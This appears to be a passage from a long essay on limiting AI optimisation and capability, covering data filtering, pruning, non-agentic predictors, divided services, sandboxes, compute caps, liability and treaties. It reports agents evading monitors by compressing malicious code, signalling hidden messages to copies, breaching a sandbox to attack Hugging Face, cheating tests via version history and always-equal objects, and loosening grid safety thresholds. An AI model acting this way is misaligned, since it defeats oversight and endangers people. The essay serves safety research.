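Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the point at which a proxy will fail, because measuring the tail of its error would require a precise statement of the true objective. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or use a model too small to be optimised past a certain point.

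This is consistent with Goldilocks' Law, since a useful setting can exist without anyone knowing where it is. But the proposed safety margin has the same problem, because a developer who doesn't know where the breaking point is cannot know how far from it training has stopped. The best available substitute is to stay close to the range people have tested, which is the purpose of a base policy.

The claim is also about what developers can know beforehand. They could instead raise the optimisation pressure gradually, have people judge the results at each stage, and reduce it when quality drops. This works if failures are frequent and mild. In Gans's example, quality falls from 0.844 for the best of four answers to 0.762 for the best of 16. If human judges mark each answer as acceptable or not, about 190 judgements at each setting are enough to make the difference twice its standard error (calculated).

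Rare failures are much harder to find this way. If the hack turned up once in a million answers, it would be chosen about 1 percent of the time after going from the best of 100 to the best of 10,000. Detecting that drop in average quality would take about 30,000 judgements at each setting (calculated). If each hack caused a blackout rather than a poor answer, and people could judge it only afterwards, the test would cause about 300 blackouts. Judging proposals before anyone carries them out avoids this, as long as the judges can recognise a hack. Gradual testing also assumes that quality declines gradually, but several of Pan and colleagues' agents got abruptly worse at a certain size.

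Continual feedback could improve the proxy during training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to collect it. When the rule indicates that some plausible true reward is about to fall, the developer collects more information about the true reward, narrows θ, and continues training. This is more promising than a fixed limit because it uses expensive human judgement where the proxy has become ambiguous, but they explored it only in a preliminary way.

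The MONA results show a risk in using such feedback. If outcomes affect the reward, the agent can learn to arrange outcomes that look good, as it did with the loan applications. Training an agent against a monitor carries the same risk. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent, trained to make money, that starts sending ransomware by email. A simple scanner on outgoing messages would probably catch it. If the developer then trained the agent to avoid setting off the scanner, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner missed it.

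Developers can reduce this problem by using a monitor only to decide when to stop training, never as part of the reward. Even then, a developer who runs many training attempts and keeps the one that passes is selecting for passing the monitor. This selection pressure is far weaker than the pressure from training directly against the monitor, but it grows with the number of attempts, so the developer would have to limit those too.

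## Limiting what a system can do and where it can act

Developers can take away some of a system's knowledge, skills or access, so that it has fewer harmful ways to over-optimise its proxy. Limits on optimisation pressure leave all three unchanged. Developers can remove dangerous knowledge or unneeded skills, build a system that predicts instead of acting, split a job among several systems, or restrict what a system can access.

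### Removing knowledge

The most direct way to keep a language model from knowing something is to leave it out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so the safeguard had to withstand attempts to train the knowledge back in.

The filter has two steps. A program first checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model drew up from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need further review, so they stay in. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selects which of the rest to remove. The classifier uses less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

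O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. For the strictest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged. The filtered models scored much lower on questions about the dangerous biology, and no better than chance on questions where they could not compare the possible answers. Filtering did not measurably lower their scores on general knowledge.

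The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

Those later safeguards include *machine unlearning*, which trains a finished model to suppress what it knows. Its general weakness is that the knowledge tends to remain in the network, where a little further training can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one method of this kind, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of text on the forbidden topic:

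| Attempt to recover the knowledge | Filtered training text | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the dangerous topic | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Further training on unrelated text | Resists | Fails quickly |
| Putting a passage with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Further training plus a passage with the answer | Fails | Fails |

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using an answer supplied in its prompt, or an agent from looking one up with a search tool. A company that runs a closed model could connect a biology database only for users it trusts, but nobody controls what users connect to an open-weight model. Using both methods together protected against more attacks than either did alone, but not against further training combined with a helpful passage in the prompt.

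The tenfold gain is also modest in absolute terms. The attack used less than 0.1 percent as much text as the original training (calculated) and took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that finding good training text may be harder for an attacker, since the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. Their evidence is limited to one subject, to multiple-choice questions, and to models that were not competitive even for their size.

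Filtering training data seems to remove knowledge more effectively than tendencies. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering removes precise facts because they come from a small share of documents, but that a model can behave badly without any precise knowledge.

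If they are right, filtering will do little about reward hacking itself. A model needs only ordinary programming knowledge to fake a test result, and a developer can't remove that knowledge from a coding model. But filtering can prevent some of the worst things a system might do for a higher score.

### Removing skills

A model that knows no virology may still be able to write software, negotiate and do accounts. A more ambitious approach is to build a model that is strong in one field and weak in the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that the most competent systems in a given field are now usually general ones. They investigate whether a network can learn a narrow skill in isolation, and whether developers can extract such a skill from a general network.

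The experiment on the first question used an artificial puzzle. A network receives 64 binary digits and four switches, each tied to four of the digits. When one switch is on, the network must output whether its four digits contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four switches are on, it must do the same for all 16 tied digits together. The network is not given any information about which digits matter.

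Of 40 networks trained only on the 16-digit puzzle, none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training also included the four easy puzzles, 27 out of 40 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. This is probably because a network that can solve the easy puzzles only has to combine their four answers to solve the hard one. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits from 64 and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 (calculated), which gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to find all 16 at once.

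If real skills build on one another in this way, a developer who wants a strong narrow model may have to train a broad one first. Michaud and colleagues stress that the puzzle is contrived and that many narrow systems do not need broad training. A self-driving car, for instance, does not have to learn from a large collection of text.

A developer who starts with a broad model can try to narrow it by *pruning*, which deletes the parts of the network that matter least for the wanted skill. In networks that had learned two families of puzzles, a little retraining after pruning for one family could often partly recover the other, because the two skills shared neurons. Michaud and colleagues fixed this in their small networks with an extra round of training that pushed the wanted skill into fewer neurons, after which they could not recover the unwanted skill.

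Michaud and colleagues also pruned a language model with about a billion parameters to specialise it in Python code. After some further training on Python, it did well, and the process needed far less data than training a small model from scratch or teching one to imitate a larger model. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had not found a separate Python component. They also did not test what else the pruned model could still do. Their results suggest that developers can make small specialised models with relatively little data, but not that those models have lost their other skills.

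This may work at the highest levels of ability if general ability is a large collection of separate skills, because developers should then be able to transfer only the ones they want. Michaud and colleagues note that if general ability instead comes from a single method that a model applies to everything, building a narrow system as strong as a general one could be difficult.

Even perfect pruning would not make a coding agent narrow in its effects, since the programs it writes can act in many other domains.

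### Removing goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a system's knowledge broad and removing its agency. The paper divides agency into three parts: intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Bengio and his colleagues think a system needs all three to escape human control, so taking away one would prevent most such risks. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has no goals, and as an extra precaution it can do very little except answer questions.

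#### How a Scientist AI would work

The design has two components. The first, a *world model*, proposes theories that could explain the data. It gives more weight to theories that are short and that make the data likely. In the usual form of this rule, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

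The second component, an *inference machine*, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be true:

probability of the answer = sum over all theories of (weight of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true).

Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage the liver, and two equally weighted theories fit the data. One gives a 90 percent chance of damage and the other gives 10 percent. The inference machine should report 50 percent. An ordinary network might have settled on the second theory during training, and would then report 10 percent with misplaced confidence.

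A Scientist AI also has to separate what is true from what people have written. If a web page claims that a drug is safe, the system should treat this as evidence that someone wrote the claim, perhaps because they were selling the drug. A language model trained to continue the page learns to write as a seller would, whereas a Scientist AI is supposed to explain why the person wrote it.

#### The safety argument

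Given the data and the starting weights, each question has a single correct probability, so a predictor that reports it has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues also expect more computation to bring the predictor's answers closer to the correct ones, whereas they expect greater ability to worsen misalignment in an agent trained for reward. If they are right about the predictor, optimising it harder would improve it, which is the opposite of what happens in over-optimisation.

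Even an honest prediction can influence events, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence, so it would have no way to make its forecast come true.

The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but a real network only approximates one and may never find the best theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to searching for mountains with only an altimeter, because the searcher can't detect a peak until they are on it. More computation also cannot make up for data that everyone has misunderstood. In 2025 they acknowledged that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on specialised theories, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI models.

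Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. A year later, a team he led published a formal version of the safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which argues that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalise coordinated deception. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI. That seems premature, because experiments are still needed to show whether a trained network meets the conditions under which a formal argument can establish safety.

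#### Turning a predictor into an agent

The main objection is that someone could easily give a predictor a goal. A user could write a short program that repeatedly prompts the predictor for what a brilliant agent would do next to make as much money as possible, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. The predictor still only predicts, but together with the program it pursues a goal. If that goal is a bad proxy, over-optimisation returns, and a more accurate predictor will produce more effective ways to exploit the proxy.

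Bengio and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees do not stop people from using the predictor inside an agent. One defence is to use a second copy of the predictor to screen questions and answers for danger. This works while the developer controls access, but anyone with their own copy could run it without the screening. Bengio and colleagues agree that technical measures are not enough and also call for regulation and international treaties.

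A predictor could also help restrain agents that other developers build anyway. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the consequences, and the operator could block the patch if the risk of harm was too high. *AI Safety* treats this as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

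The predictor's estimate is then a proxy for safety, and an agent can over-optimise it too. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that submits 10,000 harmful plans has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved, if the errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues would require the predictor to be at least as capable as the agent and make it stricter when its estimates are uncertain. Operators should also limit how often an agent can revise a rejected plan, and developers should not train the agent on the predictor's verdicts.

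### Dividing a job among services

Eric Drexler set out his proposal for many bounded services in place of one general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

Consider again the company whose general agent might hide the cancel button to keep subscribers. It could instead divide the job as follows:

1. One service reads the cancellation records and lists the most common reasons.
2. Another drafts changes to the website.
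3. A third predicts how customers would react to each draft, including how many would complain.
4. A manager chooses a draft.
5. A coding service builds it, and a testing service checks that it works.

Each service has a budget and a deadline, and stops when it has finished. The drafting service might still suggest hiding the button, but the service that predicts reactions should forecast complaints, and the manager can refuse. The coding service has no reason to hide the button on its own if its developer trained it only to build the approved design.

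The protection depends on training the services separately. If the company trained them all together on the cancellation rate, the third service might learn to forecast fewer complaints, because that would get more aggressive drafts approved. In the loan experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a model learned to send hidden signals to a copy of itself for a similar reason. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems could collude. Services that can communicate freely may also start to cooperate without any joint training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began cooperating this way, through a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned.

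#### Whether the whole becomes a general agent

Drexler's model includes services that develop new services, so the whole collection could eventually cover any task, making it as general as a single general system. Whether the collection is also an agent depends on who decides what it does next.

Suppose the company in the example replaces its manager with a planning service that checks the cancellation rate every week, commissions work from the other services and publishes the results itself. The company has built a general agent, even though none of the original services has changed. The planner doesn't need to be able to code to hide the cancel button, because it can order the change from a service that can. A short program turns a Scientist AI into an agent in much the same way.

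A company would have commercial reasons to replace the manager, since waiting for her approval takes time. A planner with a fixed list of permitted steps would be a compromise, although it could not respond to problems that require other steps.

Dividing work among services has some value even when an AI planner directs them. People can read the requests that pass between services if these are written in ordinary language, and can replace one faulty service without rebuilding the rest. But Drexler's model is much safer when a person or a fixed procedure does the planning, because splitting up the other work does not prevent an AI planner from pursuing a bad proxy.

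### Restricting access and capability

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sorts ways of avoiding hazardous capabilities by whether they limit autonomy, generality or intelligence, the three properties in Aguirre's scheme. It classes sandboxing as a limit on autonomy, unlearning as a limit on generality, and matching a model's ability to its task as a limit on intelligence.

The categories are useful but do not fit the methods exactly. A *sandbox* is a closed environment that limits what a system can affect. It reduces the system's power more than its autonomy, because an agent in a sandbox can still work for hours without human approval. Unlearning a single topic does little to reduce a model's generality when the model still covers thousands of others.

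#### Permissions

A system should have only the access its current task requires, a principle security engineers call *least privilege*. A company might let a coding agent read a project and edit a copy of it, but give it no passwords, no internet connection and no way to change the live website. A person would review the edited copy before the company used it.

Such restrictions can prevent particular hacks as well as limit the damage. Blocking changes to the tests stops an agent from passing by editing them. On SWE-Bench Pro, several models found the reference solution in a project's version history, and removing that history from the sandbox prevents this. But some hacks require only permission to write code, such as when GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text.

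The main weakness of a sandbox is that it may have holes, and an agent can gain by finding them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The hacking skill that made them useful in the test also helped them get around its limits. An isolated computer is therefore safer with an agent that knows little about security, so removing knowledge can support restrictions on access.

People can also weaken these limits. If an agent stops ten times a day to ask for permission, its user may avoid the interruptions by giving it permanent access to everything.

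#### The least capable model that will do

Many tasks do not need the most capable model. The Singapore Consensus gives simple factual questions, summaries and brainstorming as examples. A company could start with its weakest model and move to a stronger one only when people who check the work find it inadequate. This also saves money, which makes the approach easier to adopt than most safeguards.

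The experiments by Pan and colleagues offer some support for limiting capability, because several agents started to exploit their proxies only when their networks passed a certain size. But nobody knew that size beforehand, and a model just below it may look as safe as one far below it. A weaker model may also misunderstand its instructions more often. Users can also get around the restriction by splitting a dangerous job into simple questions that each look harmless.

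A weak system can still over-optimise a proxy that is easy enough to exploit. The agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had little general capability, but it learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race.

### Prevention and containment

Most of these methods contain over-optimisation rather than prevent it. Higher proxy scores still lead to worse results, but those results do less harm.

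Filtering and pruning don't change the proxy. They would have made no difference to the boat, which had no knowledge of anything outside its game. In the Hugging Face attack, a model without hacking knowledge might have been unable to break in, but it would still have had an incentive to cheat. It would also have been useless for the test, which was meant to measure how well OpenAI's agents could hack.

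Access restrictions can prevent a hack that designers already know about. A barrier across the lagoon would have stopped the boat from circling there. The boat might then have raced properly or found another group of targets to circle. Blocking one hack at a time therefore has the same nearest unblocked neighbour problem as adding one rule at a time. Access restrictions only limit the damage from hacks that nobody has thought of.

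Dividing work between separate systems can prevent hacks that take several steps. In the programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, ordinary training taught a model to write easy tests for its own code. A separate test-writing service would earn no extra reward for easy tests if its developer rewarded it only for the number of faults its tests found in other people's code. The coding service could still cheat in a single step, for example by recognising the tests.

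A Scientist AI comes closest to preventing over-optimisation in general. Its training does not reward it for bringing about any outcome, so in principle it has no gap between score and outcome to exploit. But this protects only the predictor, and an agent guided by it can still have the wrong proxy.

Containment also prevents only those harms that require access the system doesn't need for its job. A company can keep a coding agent away from its bank account because writing code does not require one. But Marklund and colleagues' agent for the electricity grid raises its score by loosening safety thresholds, and its operators may have given it control of those thresholds because the work requires adjusting them. Unless they withdraw that control and have a person make the adjustments, even perfectly isolating the agent from the rest of the company's systems would not prevent a blackout.

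## What limits would cost and whether they would be kept

An electricity company that lets only people adjust its safety thresholds loses some of the speed it wanted an AI agent for. Most limits on AI reduce performance in a similar way. Everyone who would have benefited from the faster system is worse off, and any company or country that drops the limit gains an advantage over those that keep it.

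### The work that limited systems cannot do

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, argue that limited systems cannot do the work that would most justify building advanced AI. Both worked at MIRI, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They have in mind curing cancer, or research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such work, in their view, needs a system that plans for itself:

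1. People can describe a cure for cancer but not the actions that lead to one. They have to give the system an outcome and let it find the actions.
2. Nobody can list the obstacles beforehand, so the system has to work out how to get past each one when it meets it.
3. Some obstacles call for facts and skills that the system did not have when it started. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, could work out how nerve cells carry signals because someone had noticed that some squid have nerve fibres large enough to hold an electrode.
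4. A person who decided what the system should learn next would need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's knowledge, and would slow it down a great deal.

Such a system would be roughly consequentialist, which Barnett and Gillen express as

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε.

Here a is the system's early actions, s is the later state of the world, and g is whether the system achieved its goal. MI is mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about one thing from knowing another, and ε is a small number. An observer who already knows the later state therefore learns almost nothing more about success from knowing the early actions.

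Developers can also constrain the system, but Barnett and Gillen expect it to find loopholes in simple constraints. They worry most that a system good at getting past obstacles in research will also get past the obstacles people put in its way, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Close supervision would remove much of the benefit. They are interested in systems that make research about thirty times as fast, with people doing only about 3 percent of the work.

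They accept that AI can do simpler tasks, such as writing fairly simple code, usefully and safely. The disagreement is therefore over how much of AI's value comes from the hardest tasks.

Aguirre thinks limited tools could deliver almost everything people want. One of his examples is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, which used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He would give biologists, chemists and doctors more tools like it instead of replacing these experts.

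AlphaFold is good evidence that narrow tools can do tasks with a well-defined output and plenty of data, but finding a protein's shape is only one step towards making a drug. People still have to choose which protein to target, design the trials and deal with whatever goes wrong, which Barnett and Gillen call the hard part. If a tool instantly completes steps that used to take 40 percent of a project's time, the project still takes 60 percent as long as before. Narrow tools probably cannot make research thirty times as fast, but a lot of progress is possible without that speedup.

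Aguirre accepts that cures would come later and regards this as a real loss. He thinks the delay is justified because people could still build AGI once they knew how to do so safely, and almost everyone would then share the benefits. People who died during the delay would not, and cancer alone kills about ten million a year. But even Belrose and Pope's optimistic estimate, a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, amounts to about 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, or eight years of cancer deaths (calculated). The comparison is crude, because it assumes that AGI would cure cancer immediately and that waiting would eliminate the risk. Still, a delay of a few years can be worthwhile even if the risk is small, as long as the delay reduces it.

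#### Stopping other people's AI

Barnett and Gillen also argue that a careful developer cannot make the world safe just by restraining its own systems. Many companies and governments want powerful AI, and a less careful one could release a misaligned system by accident. Barnett and Gillen know of no way to deal with this without a powerful aligned AI, such as a defence system that finds misaligned AIs and shuts them down. If they are right, a developer that limits its own systems also gives up the means of protecting people from other developers' misaligned systems.

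This claim covers only what they know of, and they say they would welcome being wrong. They later describe a good outcome as difficult but possible if people act before a powerful misaligned system exists, though this might take impressive global coordination. An agreement that stopped everyone from building such systems would make the defence system unnecessary. They first ask developers to stop trying to build powerful AI with current training methods, though they expect developers to ignore this request. Their argument is therefore strong against one company limiting itself, but much weaker against a limit that applies to everyone.

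### Competition from less limited systems

Even if everyone agreed that supervised tools were good enough, somebody could still gain by building something better. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern expects *agent AIs*, which act for themselves, to be faster and more intelligent than *tool AIs*, which only supply information for people to act on.

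If a person takes up half the time a trading firm spends on each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed while that person stays. As the program improves, the firm gains more by removing the person. Something similar happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, and later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People's main remaining contribution was preparing the openings.

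The argument about intelligence is that a system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a question, while a passive system has to work with whatever people give it. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and behave like a tool.

That proof compares the best possible systems and assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It does not show which kind of system is easier to train. Language models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, and Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

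The argument about speed is stronger, but it depends on the faster system pursuing something its owner wants. A firm that removes the person from its decisions loses someone who might notice a bad proxy. Gwern acknowledges this drawback and mentions the trading firm Knight Capital. At a firm like that, people may not be able to find a fault before the losses mount.

Both of Gwern's arguments concern autonomy. A trading program can run unsupervised and still only trade, so pressure to remove people is not in itself pressure towards generality. Carlsmith (2021) considers generality separately in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and finds incentives on both sides. Specialised systems can be better at their tasks, just as the best cameras and torches are better than the ones in an iPhone. But people carry the iPhone because one device is more convenient than several. A single assistant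 is easier to manage than separate systems for email, scheduling and travel, and a factory with flexible robots need not replace them whenever it changes its product.

Training methods can also favour generality. For jobs such as designing a railway system or running a company, there may be too little data to train a specialist model from scratch. Developers can instead train a general model on large amounts of text and then specialise it. Michaud and colleagues' pruning experiments suggest that the specialised model may keep much of its original breadth.

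Carlsmith is more cautious than Gwern about how far these pressures go. He thinks people have often wrongly predicted that a machine would need some ability because humans use it for the same task. His example in 2021 was self-driving cars, which he thought managed without much big-picture understanding. Aguirre draws a different lesson from the same example, because driving reliably enough takes extensive knowledge of the world. Carlsmith would be substantially reassured if agents that plan strategically turned out not to be uniquely useful.

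On autonomy, companies have behaved as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. The evidence on generality is less clear, because the same companies also sell specialised products built on general models.

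### Misuse and delay

A limited system can still do serious harm. Carlsmith's examples of dangerous specialists include a system that hacks into computers and copies itself, one that designs a new virus, and one that manipulates enough people to swing an election. In some of these cases, the system would be doing what a malicious user asked. Having a person approve every action offers only partial protection. Gwern notes that a tool's summary of a plan may leave out the plan's main drawback, and that people check less carefully as they come to trust a tool. Aguirre's own answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe".

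This is a good reason not to rely on limits alone, but they still make the remaining problem smaller. Carlsmith argues that people can more easily predict and correct a less capable system. Such a system also has more reason to cooperate, because it would be less likely to succeed if it tried to seize power.

A more serious difficulty is that the protection may not last. Developers have strong incentives to make their best systems more capable, so a safety method that works only on weak systems will become obsolete as those systems improve. Carlsmith suggests that limited systems could help to find a better method before that happens, but warns that they might not produce an adequate plan. Developers might then build increasingly capable systems to get one, until they built a system they could not control.

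Barnett and Gillen are more pessimistic about using limited systems for alignment research. They think this research is itself one of the hard tasks, because it requires new mathematics, large experiments and complicated engineering that all build on one another. A system limited enough to be safe would therefore be unable to do most of it.

However, their standard for useful help is the same thirtyfold increase in speed. Suppose a limited system only doubled the speed of alignment research. Researchers would then do twenty years' work during a ten-year delay, which might not be enough but would be well worth having. The same system could also double the speed of research on making AI more capable, which would shorten the delay. Limits on today's systems therefore give alignment researchers the most time when something also prevents developers from building the next, more dangerous ones.

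### Making limits binding

Competition is a weaker objection if every competitor faces the same limit. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* therefore proposes legal caps on computation, heavier liability for the most dangerous systems, and a licensing system. He wants these measures to prevent superintelligence and full AGI while still allowing powerful tools.

#### Caps on computation

The caps count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers carry out when they train or run a neural network. Aguirre suggests these starting values:

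| Quantity | Developer must report above | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation behind a model's output | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Speed at which the model runs | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

When he wrote, no trained system had reached the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on total computation. He puts the reporting threshold for speed at very roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the speed limit would be about 100,000 chips. A cluster running at that speed would take about 116 days to reach the limit on total computation (both figures are calculated).

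Aguirre chose computation because governments can measure it and because only a few companies supply the hardware. ASML alone makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes the vast majority of the chips. The chips could also help to enforce the rules. They could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters, or to stop working when their licence expired. A chip's response time could also show roughly where it was. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away (calculated).

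Computation is a poor measure of generality. A narrow system can need far less of it than a general one, as AlphaFold did compared with GPT-4. But a company could use an enormous amount to train a model that only forecasts the weather, while a small language model is fairly general with very little. Aguirre also expects that developers working under a cap on computation might use half their allowance for general training and the other half to make the model superhuman at a few tasks. That system would comply with the cap without being narrow.

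The cap on computation works better as a limit on capability, though Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Goodhart's law then applies to the regulation, because a legal limit on computation gives developers a stronger reason to get more capability out of each operation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models followed that trend, after five years 10²⁵ FLOP would give about as much capability as 10²⁷ does at the start (calculated). Regulators would have to cut the cap about a hundredfold to keep it equally strict. Aguirre accepts that computation might eventually become irrelevant and that rules based on capability or risk would then have to replace the caps.

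#### Liability for combining the three properties

The liability rules address generality more directly, because they depend on whether a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would normally be liable only if shown to be at fault. For systems with all three properties, Aguirre wants *strict* liability, which requires no proof of fault. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so each company involved in a harmful product could be held liable for all of the damage, and the companies would have to divide the bill among themselves. In some cases executives would face personal criminal liability.

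Developers could avoid the strictest rules by showing that their system lacked one of the three properties or was otherwise safe and controllable:

| System | Property it lacks | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability | High intelligence | Lower liability |
| Self-driving car | High generality | Existing regulation, with no extra liability |
| Very capable general system that cannot do much independently | High autonomy | Lower liability |
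| Full AGI | None | Strict, joint and several liability |

This gives a company a financial reason to choose a narrower or less autonomous design. But classification would be difficult, because a short program can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. Joint and several liability helps because the company that made the model could not avoid liability by leaving someone else to write that program.

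Counting properties would also rate a virology system as fairly safe if it was narrow and only answered questions. Aguirre recognises this and suggests stricter regulation for particularly dangerous subjects.

Liability cannot deter a company from causing damage much larger than it could pay for, and after a catastrophe there might be no working courts. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, but sees it as something governments could introduce quickly while they set up a licensing scheme. Under that scheme, developers of the weakest AI systems covered would only have to notify a regulator, while developers of the most capable would have to provide numerical guarantees of safety before they started.

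#### A ban and a treaty

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence but doesn't explain how to enforce it. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. One signatory stressed in *Asia Times* that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one campaigners requested in 2023.

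The signatories of the call for a ban on AI superintelligence had little else in common. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among them, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. This is evidence of broad concern, but signing a statement is much easier than giving up a product or a military advantage.

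The Statement's ban would not affect most AI, because it would apply only to an extreme combination of capability and generality. A superhuman system that covered only a few domains would be legal, and so would a general system below human level.

The ban might also be hard to lift. Scientists may not be able to agree that superintelligence is safe without building one to test, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that researchers cannot determine with current methods whether the danger is real. Experiments on weaker systems would provide some evidence, but the most important questions concern what changes when a system becomes much more capable than the people testing it. The conditions for lifting the ban might therefore go unmet for a very long time. People who think the risk is high would accept this, but it would be a serious loss to those who expect superintelligence to cure diseases.

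A ban in one country could move the work to another. Aguirre wants the United States and China to decide independently not to build superintelligence, and then to sign an agreement with other countries that lets everyone verify compliance. Each government would enforce the limits through its own laws, mostly by regulating the few large companies that make advanced chips or run big clusters. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which would put all frontier development under a single international body, though he thinks it would take even more political will.

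Verification would get harder over time as training became cheaper. Aguirre cites a finding that the same AI performance has cost about 30 percent less each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years (calculated), and far more groups could afford to carry one out secretly. Governments would also have to accept outside checks on some of their most valuable computers. Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and acknowledges that his scheme would look much like nationalising computation.

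The larger obstacle is that some governments may want superintelligence. Aguirre points out that armies themselves chose not to create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could, but admits that the record of preventing major powers from developing something they strongly want is not great. His case for a treaty therefore depends on persuading governments that a superintelligence would take power from them rather than give them more.

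Critics of restraint reject the premise that nobody could control AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire it. If the commission's members are right that the winner could control AGI, a ban would give a decisive advantage to any country that cheated. Aguirre argues that nobody could control it, in which case winning the race would be no better than losing it. A treaty is therefore easier to reach if governments agree about the danger, and events that make the danger more visible may do more to bring one about than any detail of how compliance is verified.

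#### A company's version

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, proposed a voluntary alternative in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants very capable systems that work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, within limits, and he rejects unbounded, highly autonomous systems.

In Aguirre's terms, the plan would keep high intelligence and give up some generality and autonomy. A system confined to medicine would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, so the plan is more modest than its name suggests. But another of Suleyman's main examples is an AI companion for everyone, which would have to be fairly general to be very useful. Nobody outside Microsoft enforces the plan, and the company could drop it if it began losing customers to less limited products.

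### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 provide some evidence on whether companies keep limits they set for themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The competition objection predicts almost exactly this, since Anthropic dropped the commitment at the point where keeping it would have let a rival get ahead.

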